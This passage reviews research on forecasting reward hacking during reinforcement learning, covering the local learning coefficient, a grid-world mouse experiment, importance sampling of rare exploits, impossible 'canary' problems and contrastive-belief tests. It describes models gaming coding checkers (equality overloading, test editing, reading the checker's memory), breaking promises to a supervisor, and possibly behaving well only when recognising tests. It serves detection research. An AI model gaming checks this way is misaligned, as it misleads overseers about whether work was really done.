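Beigi and colleagues' questions require examples of the exploit, but researchers can calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) without them, from a model's weights and its training score. If the LLC changed before a model started using an exploit, it could warn of exploits nobody had thought of. The best evidence so far is the grid-world experiment, where the LLC and the behaviour changed at about the same time.

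### The volume of nearly-as-good weights

Some small changes to a trained model's weights make it worse, and others make almost no difference. The set of nearby weights that perform almost as well shrinks as the allowed drop in performance gets smaller, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and its loss (how badly it performs) is zero at the best solution. This table shows the area covered by weights whose loss stays within a given tolerance, for three possible loss functions:

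| Loss | Area within 0.01 | Area within 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2 + b^2$ | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| $a^2$ (so $b$ has no effect) | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1/2 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

In the first row, both weights have to be close to zero, and making the tolerance 100 times stricter leaves a hundredth of the area. In the second row, only $a$ matters, and a tenth of the area remains. The last row is an example from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026). Either weight can take any value as long as the other is near zero, so the good solutions form a cross, and about a sixth of their area remains.

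In general, the volume of weights within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best loss is roughly

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that adds a slow correction (2 for the cross, 1 for the other rows). If a model had $d$ weights and every one of them mattered independently, $\lambda$ would be $d/2$. Neural networks have much more slack than that, since many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the model can change the matching row of the previous matrix freely without affecting its output.

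A low local learning coefficient (LLC) means that many nearby weight settings perform almost as well, and researchers call such a solution simple. A high LLC means that good performance depends on more of the weights having particular values. Two models of the same size can have very different LLCs, and so can two checkpoints of one model.

### Why a learner might keep a worse policy

Interest in the LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies Bayesian learning in models with this kind of slack. A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights an initial probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning by making a setting's probability fall exponentially with its regret (lost reward).

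For a small region around a locally best policy, they derive a quantity called the free energy:

$$F_n \approx n\,G_n + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes seen so far and $G_n$ is the policy's estimated regret. The region's share of the total probability is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. The first term penalises poor performance and the second penalises complexity. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, a simple policy with high regret can win early on and then lose to a more complex policy with lower regret. The switch happens at a critical number of episodes $n^*$, which satisfies

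$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in LLC}}{\text{difference in regret}}$$

Suppose the more complex policy's LLC is 98 higher, the gap between two policies in Elliott and colleagues' experiment, and its regret is 0.05 lower, a value chosen for illustration. The right-hand side is then 1,960, and $n^*$ is about 19,300 episodes. If the regret difference were 0.025, $n^*$ would be about 41,700.

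Forecasting a change of policy this way requires the LLC and regret of a policy that the model has not yet reached. The formula also describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns probability to every setting of the weights at once, whereas ordinary training moves a single setting step by step. Levine calls the relationship between the two a central open question. Elliott and colleagues therefore use the theory only to predict a general pattern, in which regret falls in sudden steps and the LLC rises during each step.

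### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start at a checkpoint and take a long random walk through nearby settings. Each step combines random noise with a push towards lower regret and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\bar G - G^*\right)$$

where $\bar G$ is the average regret along the walk, $G^*$ is the regret at the checkpoint, and $n\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly the walk favours low regret. If performance depends on many precise weights, the noise does more damage and the estimate is higher.

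Elliott and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 1,000, so an LLC of 126 means that regret along the walk averaged 0.126 more than at the checkpoint. Their highest phase average, 329, corresponds to an increase of 0.329. That is a large loss in a game whose best average return is below 1, so the walk evidently reached policies much worse than the checkpoint's.

The estimate also takes a lot of computation. For each checkpoint, the researchers ran five walks of 6,000 steps with 4,800 game layouts per step, or 144 million layouts in all. Wong and colleagues' coding runs used 256 responses per training step, so the same number of rollouts would be enough for more than 560,000 training steps. Anyone estimating the LLC of a language model during reinforcement learning would have to use far fewer rollouts.

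Estimating the LLC for text prediction takes less compute, because the walk can reuse existing text instead of generating new rollouts. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. It adds that this work had no reference for how far the walk may move the weights and had not separated the LLC from Fisher information, an older measure of how much each weight matters.

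A higher $n\beta$ keeps the walk close to the checkpoint and reduces bias, but makes the estimate noisier, according to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). If $n\beta$ is too low, the walk may move to a different solution. Elliott and colleagues warn that the walk can also find better weights than the checkpoint's, which in effect continues the training.

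The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights improves the score. Levine notes that at a saddle point, where some small changes still improve the score, the volume used to define the LLC doesn't shrink to zero, so the usual definition fails. While an exploit is spreading, each training step tends to increase the proxy reward, so the checkpoint is presumably not at a minimum. The LLC is therefore hardest to interpret during the steps when an early warning would be useful.

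### Stages in small transformers

Researchers first used LLC curves to divide the training of small models into stages. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC at many checkpoints. They placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages:

| Stage ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
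|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 |

The loss fell in every stage, but the LLC also fell in the third, so the LLC does not simply rise as the loss falls. The researchers then examined what the model had learned in each stage, particularly how well it used earlier text in a prompt to improve its predictions. A later version of the work, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), reports that most stages coincided with interpretable changes in the model's structure and behaviour.

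These stages would have been of limited use as warnings. A developer can recognise a plateau only after enough later checkpoints show that the curve has levelled off. Hoogland and colleagues also interpret the boundaries as marking when structures and their associated behaviours finish forming, and by then an exploit might already be common. The five stages come from a single run, although the researchers repeated a smaller experiment on linear regression with five seeds.

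### A mouse, some cheese and three policies

Elliott and colleagues looked for similar stages in reinforcement learning. Their agent is a mouse that moves around an open 11-by-11 grid until it reaches a piece of cheese. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving, discounted by 2% for each extra step. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The game has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

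The mouse usually passed through three phases, with long periods of stable behaviour and fairly sudden changes between them:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

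These figures come from 25 runs that differed only in their random seed, 23 of which showed all three phases. The overall size of the weights grew smoothly throughout, so it can't explain the jumps in the LLC at each change of phase.

The averages are well separated, but individual estimates vary a lot. If the estimates in each phase followed a normal distribution, a threshold of about 198 would misclassify 6% of the estimates from each phase. The variation also makes the critical-size rule imprecise. Moving the phase 2 LLC up or down by one standard deviation changes the 19,300 episodes in the example to about 29,800 or 9,300.

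Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC has a linear relationship with regret across the phases and rejected this ($p \approx 0.0001$). The LLC could still be redundant with regret if the relationship is curved.

A second set of estimates, which used only layouts with the cheese in the corner, provides better evidence. The phase 2 and phase 3 policies are both perfect on those layouts, so regret cannot distinguish them. Yet the LLC often spiked or abruptly changed slope when the mouse moved from one phase to the other. These estimates were much noisier than the first set, both within and between runs, but they suggest that the LLC can reflect a change in policy that the regret used to calculate it does not show.

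The mouse in phase 2 shows goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a goal that resembles the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. If training had stopped around step 2,000 in the run the paper illustrates, the mouse would have headed for the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The simpler policy can have lower free energy than the better one, and so persist, until the model has seen enough episodes.

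Elliott and colleagues suggest that reward hacking can arise in a similar way. A reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, may learn to score longer answers higher because this is simpler than judging their quality. A language model trained on those scores then learns to write long answers. This is a reasonable account of how a reward becomes flawed, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the mouse's reward was correct throughout and further training improved its behaviour.

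### Which moves first?

Elliott and colleagues report that the LLC rises when regret drops, but they don't measure which change comes first. The averages in the table can't show this either, because they come from checkpoints inside each phase and leave out the transitions. The timing also depends on how closely a policy must match a phase to count as having entered it. Tightening that criterion increased the number of checkpoints between the first two phases by up to 43%, so the choice of threshold could create or remove a short lead.

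The theory gives little reason to expect the LLC to rise before the policy changes. The LLC describes the region where the weights currently are, and it is predicted to rise during a transition. It could rise earlier only if the weights first moved to a region with a different geometry but almost the same behaviour. Something like this happened in phase 3, where the LLC gradually fell in every run while the policy barely changed. But this decline came after the last change of policy.

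The most accurate forecast in the paper does not use the LLC. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of training steps before the mouse moved from phase 1 to phase 2 was approximately

$$-180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For the main runs, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, this gives about 990 steps. The formula was never off by more than 9.1%, though the researchers fitted it to the same runs. An LLC alarm in this game would have to improve on a prediction that anyone could make from the settings before training began.

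The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly describes the evidence for the LLC across the field as mostly retrospective, with researchers finding transitions and matching them to known events after training has ended. It says that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it occurs.

### What an exploit might do to the LLC

No published study appears to have followed the LLC of a language model while it learned to exploit its reward, but the theory and the mouse experiment suggest some of the difficulties.

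A developer would first have to choose a score for calculating the LLC. With the proxy reward, the obvious choice, a rise in the LLC could reflect either progress on the intended task or a successful exploit, because both reduce regret on the proxy. In the mouse experiment, the policy that did the intended task had the highest LLC, so an alarm triggered by a rising LLC would have gone off just as the mouse learned that task.

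An exploit might even lower the LLC, because a model that returns an AlwaysEqual object for every problem is plausibly simpler than one that solves each problem separately. If the exploit is both simpler and better rewarded, the free-energy formula favours it for any number of episodes, so there is no critical size to calculate. The delay before such an exploit spreads would have to come from something else, most likely the time training takes to sample it. Lyu and colleagues' forecasts drew on this sampling time. The Bayesian theory leaves out discovery because its idealised learner considers every policy from the start.

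Calculating the LLC on the gold reward would distinguish the exploit from honest work, but the estimate would become hard to interpret as hacking spreads. Performance on the gold reward gets worse, so the checkpoint moves away from any minimum of gold regret, and the random walk would then tend to find better weights nearby. A developer with a gold reward can count the hacks directly anyway.

The corner-only estimates suggest a more promising approach, in which a developer estimates the LLC only on a fixed set of problems that the model already passes. An honest solver and a cheat can both earn full proxy reward, much as the phase 2 and phase 3 mice both perform perfectly when the cheese is in the corner. If the LLC changed while the pass rate stayed level, the model might be passing in a new way.

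The new method might also be an honest improvement, so someone would still have to read the solutions. A more basic problem is that the signal may be too small to stand out from the noise. The LLC didn't always show the mouse's change of policy, even though that change was complete, and a model that cheats in 1% of its rollouts behaves almost exactly like one that never cheats.

### Narrower and cheaper measurements

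Examining only part of the network might give a clearer signal. A weight-refined LLC keeps most of the weights fixed and lets the random walk change only the rest, such as one layer or one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). Researchers have used it to track attention heads as they take on different roles in small transformers. Elliott and colleagues propose measuring individual layers during reinforcement learning, which might reveal internal changes before they appear in the policy. But a developer who doesn't know which layer to watch would have to monitor all of them, which makes false alarms more likely.

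The work closest to reward hacking in language models uses the same kind of random walk to repair a reward model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter reward model that preferred long and heavily formatted answers. For each pair of answers in its training data, they estimated how the model's performance on a benchmark would change if that pair had more weight. They then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model.

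On comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, the original model chose correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Retraining raised this to 57% but lowered accuracy from 88% to 74% where the better answer had the more elaborate style, and overall accuracy barely changed. Retraining could remove a flaw that language models readily exploit, but the researchers needed a benchmark that already measured the bias. The result shows how to fix a known weakness in a reward, but not when a model trained on that reward would start to exploit it.

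Grokking is still the best example of an internal change that clearly comes before the change in behavior. A small network trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) gets its training examples right early on but fails on new ones for a long time, until its accuracy on them suddenly jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers worked out the algorithm that the finished network used and then measured it at earlier checkpoints. The algorithm had been growing gradually throughout the plateau, well before accuracy on new examples improved.

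That is a real lead, but the researchers could look for the algorithm only because they had already studied the finished network. Beigi and colleagues had the same advantage when they fitted their activation directions at step 200. According to the survey, current studies have not shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale language-model training.

Simpler measurements may prove more useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports a model that forecasts reward hacking between successive checkpoints, during training on human feedback, with an AUROC of 0.82. Its inputs include the reward model's uncertainty, how far the policy has drifted, and how varied the policy's outputs are. Measuring these doesn't require a random walk through the weights.

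## Could more sensitive behavioural tests give the same notice?

In the PRIME experiment, the joint score passed its threshold at step 124, 40 steps before the hack rate reached 25%. A careful count of exploits could also raise an alarm well before the rate gets that high. Later in the experiment, the log odds of hacking grew by 0.04 to 0.11 per step. If they grew at similar rates during those 40 steps, the hack rate was already between 0.4% and 6% at step 124. Even at 0.4%, a sample of 500 rollouts would contain at least one exploit about 87% of the time.

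One exploit doesn't show that hacking will spread, but an internal signal is worth using only if it beats the best available behavioural test. An activation probe didn't in the small arithmetic experiment, where a simple string match did at least as well. Counting exploits takes too many rollouts when they are much rarer than in that experiment, so researchers have looked for more sensitive tests.

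### Sampling exploits that hardly ever happen

Importance sampling deliberately makes a rare event more common, then corrects for this when estimating its rate. With a reasoning model, a researcher can begin the chain of thought with a few words that lean towards cheating and let the model continue. Many more of the continuations will be exploits. The researcher then weights each exploit by how likely the model was to begin that way by itself.

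For one problem and $m$ attempts, the estimated hack rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the opening (the prefix) used in attempt $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The model under study would write that prefix with probability $p(y_i)$, and the source of the prefixes writes it with probability $q(y_i)$.

Suppose a model facing the sorting task could begin its reasoning in only three ways:

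| Opening | Model's probability, $p$ | Source's probability, $q$ | Exploits after this opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The checker only compares..." | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 40% |
| "A special object might pass..." | 0.001 | 0.4999 | 10% |
| "First, compare the numbers..." | 0.9989 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

The true hack rate is about 0.114%, so 200 ordinary rollouts would contain no exploits 80% of the time. With 200 prefixes from the source, the researcher would expect about 40 exploits after the first opening, each weighted 0.0002, and 10 after the second, each weighted 0.002. These give an estimate of 0.014%, which is the right order of magnitude for the deliberate exploits but only about an eighth of the true overall rate.

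The missing exploits follow the ordinary opening, which the source almost never writes. About once in 50,000 repetitions of the whole experiment, one would appear with a weight of nearly 10,000 and raise the estimated probability to about 50. The average over all repetitions is therefore correct, but almost every individual estimate is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

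### EleutherAI's experiment

EleutherAI tried importance sampling on GPT-OSS-20b, using EleutherAI's own collection of coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers. It had struggled to produce hacking with reinforcement learning, so it fine-tuned the model on worked examples of exploits instead. This gave a more predictable learning curve and allowed more experiments. The test exploits differed in kind from the training exploits. In one test exploit, the checker treats the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a success, and in another, the program can search the checker's memory for the expected answer. Every problem included a hint about its flaw.

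To get natural-sounding prefixes, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on the test problems and their exploits, with no reasoning in between. When they let the donor reason before answering, it exploited the checker about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally showed that it intended to. They used the first words of that reasoning as prefixes.

The donor's five-word prefixes worked better than the alternatives. They led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts at the first checkpoint, compared with 0.5% for prefixes from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prefixes from Qwen 3 8B, a donor from another model family, led to exploits in 3.8% of attempts, but GPT-OSS was typically about three trillion times less likely to write those prefixes itself, so the resulting exploits had almost no weight.

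The researchers compared the estimates with a plain count, using 64 attempts per problem at the earlier checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Counted hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Over the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. They usually depended on one to ten successful exploits. The estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the counted rate rose. The later estimates above 100% are possible because a weight can exceed 1. A developer could not have used these estimates to certify a run as safe.

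The trend in the estimates was more informative. For each kind of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would ever exceed 10%. The slope's AUROC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. With prefixes from the Qwen donor, it was 0.63 and 0.82, and with Claude's, it was 0.27 and 0.52.

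These scores come from only 16 cases, in which 6 exploits emerged and 10 did not. Eight of the ten negatives came from control training on other data, where the model never learned to exploit. Ranking the cases only by which training data the model had seen, with ties broken at random, would order 54 of the 60 positive–negative pairs correctly on average, for a score of 0.90. Reaching 1.00 also required ranking the two exploits that failed to emerge in the exploit-trained model below the six that did. A random ordering of those eight has a 1 in 28 chance of doing this.

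EleutherAI is cautious for similar reasons. The control data differed from the exploit problems in style, format and content, which made the two kinds of training easy to tell apart. A real reinforcement learning run might also produce exploits that nobody is monitoring.

The slope still gave a signal that a plain count would have missed. The count was zero for four kinds of exploit before checkpoint 25. At least two of these must have been among the six that later passed 10%, which the slope had already ranked above every negative case by the third checkpoint.

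### Early exploits looked accidental

EleutherAI also searched the reasoning behind the counted exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploits | Exploits with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

The estimates were so low because the donor's prefixes lean towards cheating from the start, whereas most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning, like those after the third opening in the sorting example.

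The table is also evidence against the idea that the model planned exploits before it began using them. If it had, the earliest exploits should contain at least as much talk of exploiting as later ones, but they contain much less. The checkpoint 6 figure is three exploits out of four, so most of the evidence comes from checkpoint 15, where it is 35 out of 56. The AlwaysEqual example fits this pattern, since the model explained the trick long after first submitting it.

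But the table can be read in other ways. A keyword search misses plans that don't use the keywords, and a model may represent an exploit in its activations without writing about it. The hints often looked like evaluation rules or error messages, so a model could have followed one as it would any other instruction. This model also learned from worked examples of exploits, so the order of events might differ in reinforcement learning, where a model has to find exploits itself.

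The slope was predictive even though it mostly tracked deliberate exploits at a time when most exploits looked accidental. Signs of intention may therefore appear too late to warn of the first exploits but early enough to warn that exploits are about to become common.

### Can the estimates improve?

Better sources of prefixes might reduce the early errors. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared four ways of estimating the chance of a rare single-token output, and the two that used importance sampling did best. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the chance of whole harmful responses by adding a "harmful" direction to the model's activations, sampling from the altered model, and weighting the results. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000,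 and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting.

Angell and colleagues use an internal direction to steer the model rather than to probe it. A poor steering direction makes their importance-sampling estimate noisier and often too low, but unlike a probe's score, the estimate still measures the model's behaviour.

Steering in this way requires examples of the harmful behaviour. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of the model to make the event more likely, while penalising the copy for drifting too far from the original. In tests on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, they estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. But those events were the appearance of particular tokens, and the method needs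 a score for how close the copy is to producing the event, which would be much harder to write for an exploit nobody has seen. Neither group followed a model through reinforcement learning.

### Problems with no honest solution

A simpler way to expose a rare tendency to cheat is to give every checkpoint some problems that it can't solve honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such problems by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks. If a correct function returns 4 for an input of 2, they either change the test to expect 5 or keep it and add a second test that expects 5. The instructions tell the model to follow the written specification, so it can pass only by cheating.

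Suppose a model solves 90% of ordinary problems honestly and cheats on one in 20 of the rest. Its hack rate is 0.5%, so a sample of 100 rollouts has a 61% chance of containing no hacks. If it also cheats on one in 20 impossible problems, which can only be passed by cheating, 100 attempts at those have less than a 1% chance of containing no hacks. The developer doesn't need a gold reward or a list of exploits, because any pass counts as a hack. Besides editing the tests, the models in Zhong and colleagues' experiments overloaded Python's equality operator, counted how often a function was called, and wrote special cases for particular tests.

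The problems have to be impossible because of what the altered tests require, not because the test file is broken. Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that either the benchmark's own solution or an empty submission could pass. But both would fail a test file that doesn't run, so this check would keep it. When *It's Just a Small Weapon* reused the tasks, it excluded 54 of 348 one-value changes and 66 of 348 contradictory ones in the larger benchmark because the alteration broke the test file.

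The measured rate also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory problems fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report flawed tests. A test with a strict prompt could therefore miss the problem while the same model freely exploits its training environment. A developer would do better to test with the training prompt and keep it fixed across checkpoints.

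A test designer can also plant an exploit and record its use automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* did this in text games, for example with a hidden solution file that the model was not supposed to read, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applied the idea to command-line tasks. Detection is reliable only for flaws that the designer thought of.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends treating a pass on a planted problem, or "canary", as an alarm to investigate. A pass could come from an ambiguous problem or an unrelated bug, and a selective exploit might avoid the canary. EleutherAI had earlier listed the usefulness of canaries for monitoring as an open question, and no published study appears to have measured how early canaries give warning during reinforcement learning.

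Developers may also think of the right canary too late. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its 2026 security incidents. It has since added a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. The task is faulty and can't be solved within the permitted scope.

### Which side does the model take?

Canaries detect a model that already cheats when it has no honest option. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which tests for a broader tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. They note that ordinary behaviour can't reveal this tendency when the grader rewards what the user wants, so their test makes the model believe that the grader and the user disagree.

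They fine-tune one copy of a checkpoint on invented articles and memos, in which graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. Then they measure

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{user wants not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{user wants } f)$$

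where $R$ is the share of programs with feature $f$. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to mention both parties, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same style.

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and in each case the average gap grew between the first and last checkpoints. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

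A test of honesty gave a larger difference. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

The invented documents never mention an exploit, so the test could in principle warn of unknown ones. In gpt-oss-120b, training that produced reward hacking raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points, and in Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise during training might be an early warning, but say this needs further work. Their before-and-after comparisons don't show when the gap rose. In the o3 run, the gap grew while successful hacking stayed very low, so there was no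 known onset of hacking that the rise could have preceded.

The test would also miss exploits that don't depend on beliefs about a grader, as was probably true of Prime Intellect's bonus words. Conversely, a model that follows the grader closely may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Forecasting onset before training starts

An even earlier behavioural warning is possible if the developer has already watched similar runs. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that gives each training problem a probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other result. At each simulated step, it samples rollouts and updates these probabilities. A hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely.

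The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking in half of its rollouts. Across eight training recipes, its error for the median onset was 11.3%, about half the error from using five real runs of each recipe. For an onset at step 164, an 11.3% error would be about 19 steps.

The forecast describes a typical run, so a developer can't use it to predict that a model will start hacking unusually early in a particular run. It also requires earlier runs on the same set of problems and a way to recognise the exploit. An internal signal could still help by showing where an individual run departs from the forecast.

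### Cost, known exploits and lead

| Test | Main cost | Needs known exploits? | Evidence of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Hundreds of rollouts per checkpoint, and a gold reward | No | Depends on the two thresholds |
| Importance sampling with a donor | A second fine-tuned model, then a few completions per problem and prefix length | Yes, as training examples | Ranked 16 cases correctly from three checkpoints, without reinforcement learning |
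| Impossible problems | A set of altered tests, and one or more attempts at each | No | Apparently unmeasured |
| Simulated training | About ten smaller runs | Yes | 11.3% error in median onset, before training |
| Contrastive beliefs | 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint in the o3 study | No | Gap rose, with no hacking onset to compare |
| Direct questions (PRIME) | Written answers about a fixed set of hacks, and a judge | Yes | About 40 steps in one model |

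Testing contrastive beliefs at every checkpoint would take by far the most compute. The 36 copies trained on about 20 million tokens each, for a total of about 720 million per checkpoint, although a developer interested in one coding habit and one conflict would need only two copies. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the test worked reliably.

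Impossible problems look like the best first choice because they take few resources and can reveal exploits nobody anticipated. Their main weakness is that a model may recognise them as tests and behave well for that reason. In that case, an activation signal could be worth the extra resources, provided it responds to the exploit as well as to the model's recognition that it is being tested.

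## How should a claim of early warning be tested?

A developer who pauses a training run because of an alarm is relying on a forecast. Researchers who forecast floods, epileptic seizures and sudden changes in ecosystems have already encountered many of the ways forecasts fail, and their remedies apply to training runs with little change.

### Fixing the rules before the run

Researchers have to fix the onset criterion and the alarm threshold before they see the results, because moving either one changes the lead. Wang and colleagues chose all 12 threshold combinations for CHERRL's onsets in advance.

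An alarm can use only the information a developer would have at that step. Wang and colleagues also built a detector without this restriction. It is a language model with analysis tools that reads a run's log of prompts, outputs and overall scores and estimates when hacking began. The researchers did not tell it which feature they had planted. In five of the six hacking runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset. A simpler monitor that judged the model's reasoning at 16 sampled steps missed the hacking in three runs.

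Wang and colleagues describe the detector as retrospective. It works on the finished log and finds the exploit by comparing early outputs with late ones. In one run it put the onset at step 86, five steps before the reference onset. This was not a five-step warning, because a developer at step 86 would not have had the later outputs the detector used.

Smoothing can also introduce future information. CHERRL's onset curves average each step with the two before it and the two after. This is harmless for dating an onset, but an alarm smoothed the same way would come two steps late. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* describes a worse case, where the averaging window includes the event itself. A sudden change raises the usual warning indicators (variance, and the correlation between successive measurements), so part of the event can look like a sign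 that came before it. A probe score averaged over steps 140 to 180 would have this problem if hacking rose sharply at step 164.

### Which alarms count as correct?

An alarm at step 1 comes before any onset, so it has the longest possible lead. Seizure researchers avoid rewarding such alarms by counting an alarm as correct only if a seizure begins within a set period after it. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* also describes a test against chance, in which researchers randomly shift the recorded seizure times and check how often the same alarms would still have been correct.

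The equivalent for training would be to swap the onsets of different runs. If the alarm from one run predicts another run's onset as well as its own, the signal only tracks how long the model has been training. This would be a useful check on Beigi and colleagues' joint score, which may partly reflect training time.

A fair comparison between a signal and a count of exploits gives both the same false-alarm rate. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this for rain warnings by adjusting every detector until it goes off equally often, on average, when nothing has changed. Without this step, the detector with the lowest threshold tends to have the longest lead. For exploits, a researcher could set thresholds for the probe and the count so that each goes off in one in 20 negative runs, and then compare their leads.

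### How many runs are enough?

Many studies of warning signals examine only cases where the event happened. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains that this is misleading because a chance fluctuation may have raised the indicator before a collapse, and might even have helped cause the collapse. Measuring how often the indicator rises without a collapse following requires studying systems that did not collapse.

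The number of negative runs limits how low a false-alarm rate a study can establish, just as the number of clean rollouts limits how low a hack rate can be. If a monitor stays silent in all $n$ runs, the same calculation, $(1-f)^n = 0.05$, gives these limits for the false-alarm rate $f$:

| Negative runs, none with an alarm | False-alarm rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
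| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A perfect record on ten negative runs is therefore weak evidence. The same calculation applies to successes. If an alarm comes before onset in all five hacking runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%. If it does so in all of 30 runs, that lower limit rises to about 90%.

Whether a developer should believe an alarm also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose one run in ten hacks, and the monitor catches 90% of those runs and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, it catches 90 of the 100 that hack and also goes off in 45 of the 900 that don't. The share of alarms that are right is

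$$\frac{90}{90+45} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If only one run in a hundred hacks, about 15% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. Two correct alarms out of three may be enough if an alarm only leads someone to read a few hundred rollouts, but that rate would be a poor basis for abandoning an expensive run.

The false-alarm rate here is per run, but the rate given for a probe's threshold is usually per example or per checkpoint. If errors are independent, a monitor that raises a false alarm at 1% of checkpoints will raise at least one in 39% of runs with 50 checkpoints. At that rate, only one alarm in five would be correct in the example above. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are probably correlated, which lowers the per-run rate, but researchers have to measure whole runs to find out by how much.

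### A forecast that met most of these tests

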